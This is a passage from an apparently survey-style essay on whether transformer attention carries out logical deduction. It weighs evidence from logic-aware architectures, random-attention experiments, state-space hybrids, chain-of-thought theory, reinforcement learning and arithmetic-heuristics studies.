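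The second range is suspicious because a gap of 81 points means that BERT scored at most 19% on a length it had trained on. Something other than its architecture probably lowered its score. Chen took BERT's results from an earlier paper instead of retraining it. The comparison with a graph attention network is more informative, because that network received the family relations directly and didn't have to extract them from a story. FOLNet was competitive with it on lengths used in training and beat it by 10 to 20 points at ten steps. Trans is designed for composing relations like these, but Chen didn't test FOLNet on CLUTRR without trans.

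### More explicit logic in other models

In *Enhancing Transformers for Generalizable First-Order Logical Entailment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested transformers on queries to a knowledge graph, a large collection of facts such as who was born where. The models had to answer from facts stored in their parameters. Plain transformers did better than earlier methods designed for this task. They also found that some common design choices, including the position encoding, suited the task badly. Their logic-aware architecture, TEGA, generalised significantly better. Logical design can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee better results than a general-purpose network.

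A different approach is to make a transformer's logic exact. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a feed-forward unit that reads two quantities $A$ and $B$ from a token's vector, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$A \cdot B \qquad \text{and} \qquad A\,(1-B)$$

The first is "A and B", and the second is "A and not B". Ben and Clara had probabilities of citizenship of 0.98 and 0.12, so the unit gives 0.12 for "both are citizens" and 0.86 for "only Ben is a citizen". Both numbers are right if the two facts are independent. The sum of logits in FOLNet's derivation instead gave 0.88 for "both are citizens".

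Oskin's *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) presents a whole language model of this kind, with 125 million parameters. Fuzzy set operations replace the usual feed-forward units, and attention also has a Boolean form. The feed-forward layers also contain a quantifier, which a companion paper, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), describes as something between "some earlier token" and "what proportion of earlier tokens", with a learned rate of forgetting. The quantifier picks up grammatical dependencies in which one word permits another, as "not" permits a later "any".

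The finished model predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer and scored about the same on other tests, but it was easier to interpret. In the versions of attention that Oskin tried, 44–62% of the value channels became clear detectors of particular features. If transformers reasoned well because they approximate logic, we might expect exact logic to make them better. The similar scores are only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the two tests named in the abstract involve little deduction. LAMBADA tests predicting a passage's last word, and BLiMP tests recognising correct grammar.

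Restricting attention sometimes helps reasoning more than adding to it. Suppose a model has to learn that Ana is a citizen if both her parents, Ben and Clara, are citizens, but Ben is a citizen in every training example. The simpler rule that Ana is a citizen if Clara is also fits all the data, so the model may learn that instead and fail when Ben isn't a citizen. Transformers often make this kind of mistake on Boolean problems. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple attention mask, which limits where tokens can attend, is often enough for near-perfect answers on the unseen cases. Attention has the same formula with and without the mask, so the formula doesn't determine whether a model learns the logical rule or the simpler one.

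### Random attention

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, worked in the opposite direction and took abilities away from attention. They compared a standard transformer with three variants:

- In the first, the feed-forward layers keep their random starting weights.
- In the second, the query and key matrices keep their random starting weights. Attention still depends on the text, because the token vectors that go into these matrices do.
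- In the third, called MixiT, the attention weights themselves are random and fixed, so every text gets the same ones.

The k-hop task in the table is the chain of lookups that Sanford and colleagues studied. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 key-value pairs and has to give the value for one of the keys.

| Task | Standard | Frozen feed-forward | Frozen queries and keys | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
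| k-hop | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| ten-digit addition | 98.58% | – | 100% | 100% |
| balanced brackets | 95.80% | – | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| sentiment of reviews | 90.55% | – | 90.86% | 92.56% |

MixiT's score on retrieval is no better than guessing. The number of pairs varied evenly between 1 and 30, so a model that picked a value from the prompt at random would be right about 13% of the time.

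It also succeeds at addition, even though carrying a digit requires some logic. The digits of a ten-digit number are always in the same places, so the model doesn't have to search for them. Fixed weights can bring the digits together, and the trained feed-forward layers can then add them and handle the carrying. In k-hop, the relevant positions change with every string, so the model has to find them each time.

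The model with frozen queries and keys shows that a transformer can look things up without learning its query and key matrices. Even a frozen random matrix assigns a score to every pair of token vectors, and training can change the vectors until the right pairs get high scores. Dong and colleagues found that this model develops induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They also proved that one layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of the tokens so far, for inputs within a bounded range.

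They call this model competitive at predicting text, which is fair for one of their two datasets. On educational web pages, its perplexity was about 24, compared with 21 for the standard model and 59 for MixiT. On Wikipedia articles, it was further behind the standard model, at about 22 compared with 16, while MixiT was at 42.

On Chen's account, the score for a pair of tokens is the logit of a relation such as "was born in", which the network deduces from the tokens' properties. These results suggest that the network can leave the rule for that relation random and learn suitable properties instead. It still needs a score that depends on the tokens. This is good evidence that selecting tokens by content matters for chained lookups. Deduction from a prompt requires such lookups, but so does tracing forwarded phone calls, and none of the tasks here requires a model to combine premises.

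### Which part applies the rule?

If an attention head only has to find the right tokens, the feed-forward layer may do the logic. *A Implies B* (Hong et al.) found only small effects from feed-forward layers, but its method couldn't rule out that possibility.

Shin and Matzinger showed with hand-built models that attention can either fetch the previous token's category or work out the answer itself. They also trained models by gradient descent, without fixing the method by hand, and could push a one-layer model towards either method by adding a penalty during training.

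The model did much better when a penalty pushed it towards fetching than when one pushed it towards working out the answer inside attention. It did best with no penalty, when it combined both methods. So even in a network this simple, training didn't cleanly separate fetching from working out the answer. The model had no softmax, which makes it easier for a product of query and key to carry an answer, so ordinary attention might rely more on fetching.

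Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, gives a construction with a clear division. The task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. One attention head fetches the left neighbour and another fetches the right one. With 1 written as +1 and 0 as −1, the feed-forward layer then has eight units, one for each possible pattern. The unit for the pattern 1, 0, 1 computes

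$$\text{ReLU}(z_L - z_C + z_R - 2)$$

where $z_L$, $z_C$ and $z_R$ are the values of the left, centre and right cells. It outputs 1 if the pattern matches and 0 otherwise, because a single wrong cell lowers the sum from 3 to at most 1. The output layer then only has to know which patterns should produce a 1. One transformer layer can therefore apply any rule with three yes-or-no inputs, including "and", "or" and rules that no weighted average can express.

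This doesn't require very sharp attention. A head's output has the right sign as long as the head puts more than half its weight on the right cell, and the feed-forward layer can complete the computation if that weight is close enough to 1.

The construction shows what a layer can do, and Gray also looked at what trained models learned. The models were trained on the rule "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1. Gray hid the correct output for one of the eight patterns throughout training, so a two-layer model could learn that output only from the errors a wrong guess caused in later steps. In two models that learned the hidden output perfectly, the neighbours' values became partly readable after the first layer, but the answer appeared only after the second. In one of them, a unit in the second feed-forward layer was on whenever the answer was 1 and off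 whenever it was 0.

This fits a model that first gathers the cells and then applies the rule. However, the second layer contains both attention and a feed-forward network, and these tests mostly compare whole layers, so they don't prove that the feed-forward network did the computing. Other arrangements are also possible, since Vompa and Tammet's models applied rules with several premises without any feed-forward layers.

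The type of training mattered as much as the architecture. Twenty models with the same attention layers trained on a more complicated rule with eight hidden patterns. For ten of them, training let errors in later steps correct earlier predictions, and all ten learned the missing cases. The other ten only had to predict one step, and none of them did.

Dong and colleagues found that small models relied more on trained feed-forward layers than on trained queries and keys to store facts. They had the models memorise about 262,000 random pairs. The standard model recalled all of them, the model with frozen queries and keys recalled 69%, and the one with frozen feed-forward layers recalled 19%. The last model had only half as many trainable parameters, but it also stored less per parameter. If a deduction needs a fact that isn't in the prompt, such as that Boston is in the USA, the feed-forward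 layers probably supply most of it.

### Bypassing attention in a trained model

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, bypassed attention in one layer at a time by making each token attend only to itself. They did this in six language models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. They preferred this method to setting attention's output to zero, which can make a model produce gibberish merely because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs.

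Bypassing attention in an early layer usually reduced a model's performance to chance. Bypassing it in the last quarter of the layers hardly affected most benchmark scores, but made the models much less likely to reproduce passages from their training data. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in early layers is crucial for reasoning and that attention in later layers mainly contributes to memorisation.

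Their reasoning benchmarks make this conclusion doubtful. PIQA contains questions about everyday physical situations, and ARC-Easy contains questions about school science. Both depend more on knowledge than on combining premises from a prompt. Scores fell less on these two tasks than on LAMBADA and HellaSwag, which the researchers count as language understanding. To predict the last word in LAMBADA, a model often has to find it earlier in the passage, so we would expect this task to need attention more.

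Some high scores were also misleading, because models sometimes did well on a benchmark with attention bypassed in the first layer even though they could no longer write coherent text. Attention was bypassed in only one layer at a time, so the other layers may have compensated.

### Networks with little or no attention

Some tasks that look logical don't need attention. On one of Gray's more complicated cellular automata, a convolutional network, which only combines neighbouring cells, scored 100% on the hidden patterns, while the transformer scored 96.7%. Li and Cotterell's LSTMs also did better than transformers on patterns of symbols. In both cases, the network can find what it needs in a fixed place or keep track of it as it reads.

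A long prompt full of facts is harder, because any of them might be needed later. Transformers differ from their current competitors mainly in how they store earlier text. State-space models such as Mamba read a text from start to finish and update a fixed-size memory after each token. Linear attention, which the Dragon Hatchling uses, works in a similar way. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text.

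A fixed memory sets a limit that training cannot remove. If a text gives each of $n$ people one of 1,000 possible birthplaces, a model that can answer a question about any of them must store about $10n$ bits before the question appears. This is very little for 30 people, but it exceeds any fixed memory if the text lists enough people.

Experiments with large models show the same weakness. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but they were worse at learning from examples in the prompt and at copying from it, as when finding a number in a phone book given in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in about 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, by 2.65 points on average.

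Hybrids can also reason at length. *M1: Towards Scalable Test-Time Compute with Mamba Reasoning Models* (Junxiong Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one. On competition mathematics, M1 matched transformers of similar size that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. M1 also learned from existing reasoning models, so this result shows that a hybrid can learn such reasoning from other models, but not whether it would develop it as easily on its own.

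*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Aviv Bick, Eric Xing and Albert Gu, 2025) traces much of the gap between transformers and state-space models to a few heads. Some gather the content of a passage at one token, and others retrieve it from there. Disabling a single such head in a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its MMLU score from 66% to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. State-space models develop similar heads, but these spread their weight too smoothly to retrieve one item precisely. In hybrids, the remaining attention layers take over the retrieval.

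Good reasoning therefore doesn't require softmax attention in every layer, though a few layers of it help a lot. This is awkward for the claim that transformers reason well because of the logical form of the weighted sum. Linear attention fits Chen's derivation better than ordinary attention does, because it leaves out the softmax that Chen had to add as a separate step. If the claim were right, removing softmax should do little harm. But models without softmax have trouble picking out one item among many, an ability the derivation doesn't explain.

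## What else could explain why transformers reason well?

The best-supported alternative is that models reason well because they write out intermediate steps, which lets them do far more sequential computation than their layers alone allow. Training explains why they write useful steps. Some apparent reasoning also comes from combining many simple patterns. Attention could still perform a logical operation, but it would account for less of the models' reasoning ability.

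### What has to be explained

Chen cites the paper on chain of thought and another on Minerva as evidence of strong reasoning. Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, also wrote out its solutions. Both results therefore depended on written steps, and Minerva's also depended on specialised training data.

In June 2026, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 were right about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. The length of question that models can answer with that accuracy has doubled about once a year. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning. Over three years, the slower rate gives an 8-fold increase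 and the faster one a 64-fold increase.

Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. That estimate is rough because it compares two trends from different kinds of tasks. Models have also improved without written reasoning, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Written steps as extra depth

When a transformer writes down an intermediate result, the next pass through its layers can start from that result. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this an increase in "effective depth". A five-layer model that writes 20 tokens can apply up to 100 layers one after another.

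*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve when each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve | What they gain |
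|---|---|---|
| none | at most TC⁰ | – |
| about $\log n$ | at most what a computer with very little memory can solve | no known reasoning problem |
| about $n$ | at least everything a finite-state machine can | tracking a changing state |
| any polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | deduction with Horn clauses |

The last row is directly relevant to the logical explanation. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of Horn clauses is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Unless TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, which few experts believe, no transformer of fixed depth can decide every case in a single pass, whatever operation attention performs. Some transformer can decide every case if it writes out enough intermediate steps.

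These results assume numbers with about $\log n$ bits. The constructions use strict masking, attention that splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens, and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that models whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve if they write $T$ steps.

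Merrill and Sabharwal's proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find out what is on the tape at its current position, the transformer has to look up an earlier token that was at the same position. The difficulty is that attention computes averages, so position 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/20 at the twentieth. The proof solves this with

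$$\phi(x,y) = \text{layer\_norm}(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y)$$

where layer normalisation rescales the vector to length one. The inputs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) give the same vector, so their dot product is 1. Different positions always give a smaller dot product. A query can therefore pick out the matching key, and attention works as an exact lookup in the text the model has already written.

Feng and colleagues studied more familiar tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They kept the numbers simple by using remainders after division by a prime. Under a standard conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can answer all such problems directly. But a transformer with five layers, five heads per layer and a fixed width can evaluate expressions of any length by writing out one operation at a time, though the values of its weights may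 have to grow with the length. Four layers are enough for the equations.

In these constructions, attention heads bring together the numbers needed for a calculation, each by either copying the content of one earlier position or averaging over several. The feed-forward layers then do the calculation by multiplying numbers, choosing between options and looking up results in a table.

Feng and colleagues also proved that recurrent networks of fixed size can't solve these tasks with the same written steps. This is probably because each new line copies most of the previous one. A transformer can use attention to look back at the previous line, but a fixed-size memory can't always hold it. So even if transformers reason well because they write out steps, attention may be why those steps help them so much.

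### Deleting the steps

If transformers reason well because they write out intermediate steps, a model should lose most of its ability when researchers delete those steps, even though its attention is unchanged. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task equivalent to rotating a dodecahedron, a solid with 12 identical faces. The dodecahedron can sit in 60 orientations, and the model has to name the final one after a list of rotations, whose order matters. The comparison task is like turning a dial with 60 positions, where order doesn't matter and the model can add up the turns.

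Small transformers that wrote down every intermediate orientation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models trained to answer directly also did no better than guessing on the dodecahedron after 128 rotations, but they remained fully accurate on the dial. The dodecahedron is therefore hard because each orientation depends on the one before it in a way that adding up the rotations can't replace, not because of the length of the list or the number of possible answers.

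Depth limits how many steps a model can track when it answers directly. Two-layer models tracked about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110.

The depth limit doesn't explain every failure. Models trained to write down only some of the intermediate orientations never did better than guessing. They had to combine just a few rotations per step, and a four-layer model can combine about 30 when it gets feedback after every rotation. Training must therefore have failed to find a solution that the network could express.

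The same problem affects the results for larger models. Given the rotations in English and allowed to write out its reasoning, Qwen3-32B named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% of the time after eight. Without written reasoning, no Qwen3 model scored above 3%, and they did just as badly on the dial. A model with dozens of layers should have enough depth for four rotations, and the dial has no depth limit. The scores without written reasoning therefore show what the models had learned to do in a single pass, which was much less than a transformer can do.

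Deleting the reasoning lowered four open models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. It lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Part of this loss may come from the unusual prompt, since these models rarely have to answer without reasoning first.

He and colleagues also scrambled the reasoning instead of deleting it. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deletion did. When they cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the AIME in half, it got 33% of the problems right, and the first half already stated the answer for 38%. By the time these models answer, the reasoning has already taken place, and they mostly need to look up the sentence that contains the answer.

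Extra tokens can help even when they carry no reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), meaningless filler improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers without written steps. The filler helped only if it came after the question, which makes sense because earlier filler can't attend to the question. As He and colleagues point out, filler adds room for parallel work but no depth, so it can replace written steps only on tasks that don't need many operations in sequence.

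The written steps must also be small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that breaks 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40. It gets the digits and zeros right but fails when it has to add as many as nine numbers at once, and it scores 0% on multi-digit multiplication. The paper attributes this to the model's depth, although inadequate training could produce the same result.

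Larger models often write more when a problem requires more computation, but the relationship is only approximate. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low setting used about 1,400 tokens per question on diagram tasks in TC⁰, 1,100 on a class of problems believed to be somewhat harder, and 5,200 to 6,100 on two classes believed to be harder still.

### What training adds

Writing out steps helps a model only if the steps are right. Many current models learn to write useful steps through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, and if the final answer is correct, training makes that attempt more likely, without anyone having to grade the steps.

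*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can produce step-by-step reasoning in a simple case. The prompt lists the links of two chains, such as A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S, and then a starting point, such as B. The model has to name the end of the chain containing that point, here D. It can write any number of intermediate points first, and the reward depends only on which end it reaches. Under a standard conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for chains of every length without writing intermediate points.

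The model could also earn the reward inefficiently, by wandering back and forth until it happens to reach the right end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training instead leads it to follow the chain link by link, provided that enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. If $c$ is the share of such problems and $n$ the length of the chains, the time needed to bring the probability of a wrong step below $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to

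$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If every problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the model, before training, has a 20% chance at each step of jumping to an unrelated point, and otherwise moves forward. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Starting three steps from the end, it has a 51% chance of avoiding all jumps, so it is right 76% of the time. Starting thirty steps from the end, it almost certainly jumps at some point, so it is right 50.1% of the time. At that distance, a slightly better step makes almost no difference to the reward, so training has almost no signal to learn from.

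The proof covers a one-layer transformer without softmax or feed-forward layers. Training adjusts only the matrix that produces the attention scores, and the model must start with a slight preference for moving forward. The theorem also requires a training set with no problems of medium difficulty, a requirement the researchers think is only a limitation of their proof. In their experiments, the results held without most of these assumptions.

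They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15. After training only on level 15, it scored 52.9%. After training on levels 1 to 15, it scored 96.2%. After training on levels 1 to 10, it scored 91.6%, although it had never trained on a problem as hard as those in the test. The network, its attention and the reward were the same each time, so the difference in scores came from the choice of training problems and can't be explained by the logical form of attention.

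The trained model's method still resembles logic. On a version of the task where the relevant variables form a single chain, Ran-Milo and colleagues had a language model examine 100 of the trained model's correct solutions. In 98 of them, the trained model first traced the chain back from the target variable (backward chaining) and then computed the values forward (forward chaining). It did this in the text it wrote instead of in its layers.

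Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for written steps. After He and colleagues used it to train models on the dodecahedron task, the models scored 71% to 80% with written steps and no better than guessing without them.

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already reason to some extent, and that ability has to come from earlier training. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for its source in the pretraining data of two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each document in a sample of 5 million affected the models' answers to 80 questions, half of them factual and half simple mathematical problems that the models solved step by step. Retraining a model without each document would have taken far too much computation, so they approximated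 its effect from how each document and each answer would change the model's weights.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical problems it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one mathematical problem usually influenced others of the same type with different numbers. Many of the most influential documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code.

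This suggests that the models learned procedures from the text and didn't just look up stored answers. But Ruis and colleagues tested only three simple types of problem. They also estimated the documents' effect only on feed-forward layers, so the study can't show how those documents shaped attention.

The size of a network's random starting weights can affect whether it learns a rule or memorises answers. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, trained small transformers on a mixture of sums, which follow a rule, and random answers, which a model can only memorise. With small starting weights, the transformers learned the rule first and could apply it to new combinations. With large ones, they memorised everything at about the same speed and failed on new combinations. A network without attention also favoured the rule when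 its starting weights were small, so this effect doesn't require attention.

The main weakness of the training account is that it explains where a skill comes from but not how the network carries it out. It also doesn't explain why transformers should reason better than other networks trained on the same data. If training were enough, those networks should reason equally well. The hybrid model M1's results in mathematics fit this prediction, but models without softmax attention have trouble with lookup in long prompts, which doesn't fit.

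### Pattern matching and heuristics

A more sceptical view is that models don't apply rules at all, or apply them only to problems like those in their training data. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for this in *Faith and Fate*. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles about houses and their owners, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right.

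They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. The sub-calculations in problems the models solved correctly appeared more often in the training data than those in problems they got wrong. When GPT-3 correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it hadn't trained on, 82.3% of its solutions contained at least one mistake in the written steps, so those answers can't have come from following the steps correctly.

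These results are now mostly outdated as a measure of ability. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that most of the models it tested in 2026 solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps. The best models still can't do five-digit multiplication without written steps. The three-digit results don't refute the pattern-matching account, because a large model could memorise many of the products. There are only 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, compared with about 8 billion pairs of five-digit numbers.

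Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors accumulate over steps. If each step has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong, a solution with $n$ steps is entirely correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 100 steps, that probability is 37% at an error rate of 1% and 90% at an error rate of 0.1%. The argument is correct under its assumptions, but it sets no fixed limit on solution length, because better training can lower the error rate and a model that checks its work can correct mistakes.

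Long problems are still difficult for reasoning models. *CogniLoad* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-0528 on logic puzzles of increasing length. The last row of the table shows the results we would expect if the error rate per unit of length stayed the same as in the shortest puzzles.

| Puzzle length | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 87% | 56% | 27% |
| Expected at a constant error rate | 97% | 93% | 86% | 68% |

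As puzzles got longer, accuracy fell much faster than it would with a constant error rate per part, so the model was more likely to make an error on each part of a long puzzle than on each part of a short one. This could happen because lookup is less reliable in a longer text, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that. A model that applied exact rules at every step would not show this decline.

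The heuristics account is more specific about what happens inside a model. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with many feed-forward neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 43 + 28, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 65 and 80, and another might raise the scores of answers that end in 1. The model adds up these contributions, and 71 gets the highest score because it is the only number that both neurons raise. The model gets the right answer without carrying a digit.

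Combining heuristics is an alternative to the view that models calculate by applying rules, at least for arithmetic in a single pass, but it isn't the same as memorising. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on four-digit addition with wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. The models first learned to add, and early in training they gave the correct sums even for the examples with wrong answers. Later they memorised the wrong answers as well.

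Even after memorising wrong answers, the models continued to compute the right ones. Du and colleagues read off the first digit of the models' provisional answers to the memorised examples after each layer. After an intermediate layer, this digit matched the correct sum about 50% of the time and the memorised answer about 10% of the time. By the last layer, it almost always matched the memorised answer. The neurons that responded to patterns in the numbers had shifted slightly to accommodate the exceptions.

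In another task, the models had to combine two facts, for example to work out who Adam's mentor has a crush on. Removing the mentor's identity from the internal vectors also made memorised wrong answers less likely, although a model that had simply stored those answers could produce them without identifying the mentor. Memorisation in these models therefore depended on the same intermediate results as reasoning.

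If a model reasons by matching patterns, its accuracy should depend on how often it has seen similar numbers, names or combinations. If it applies logical rules, only the form of the problem should matter. There is some evidence for both. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model solved trees it had never seen, while GPT-2 was less reliable on syllogisms with real words than on those with letters.

### Which of these accounts leave room for logic in attention?

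Of these three explanations, only the heuristics account conflicts with the logical account over what the network computes, and only for some tasks. If feed-forward neurons find a sum by combining patterns, then attention doesn't deduce it. But a model could use heuristics for arithmetic and still use attention to look up rules in a prompt, as the circuit studies suggest.

The training account is compatible with almost any mechanism. Reinforcement learning may well teach a model to use attention for rule lookup. It does almost exactly that in Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof, where the one-layer model learns to attend from its current point to the link that leads onward. As in the tree task, each link acts as a rule with one premise. The model applies one rule per pass, and the text it writes records the chain of steps.

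Written steps and logical attention can also work together, because the model still has to produce each step. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) examined how trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer do this. One task was parity, which the four-layer models of Altabaa and colleagues couldn't learn even for eight symbols. In *Iteration Head*, the model writes down after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so each step needs only the previous result and the next symbol.

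The head in the first layer attends to the marker at the end of the input, which lets the model compute how many symbols it has already processed. The head in the second layer then fetches the next symbol. The previous result is already available because it is the last token the model wrote. The feed-forward layer combines this result with the fetched symbol to produce the new result.

To test this division of labour, Cabannes and colleagues first trained a model only to copy its input. They then retrained just the second feed-forward layer on parity, leaving attention unchanged, and the model reached 100% accuracy. The heads attended to the same positions whether the symbols there were 0 or 1, so their selection of premises didn't depend on whether the premises were true.

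Each step of computing parity is an "exclusive or", and the model divides the work much as Gray's construction does, except that it stores each result in the text for the next step. A larger model might divide the work differently, but this one reasons step by step, and the only logical operation its attention performs is finding the right token.
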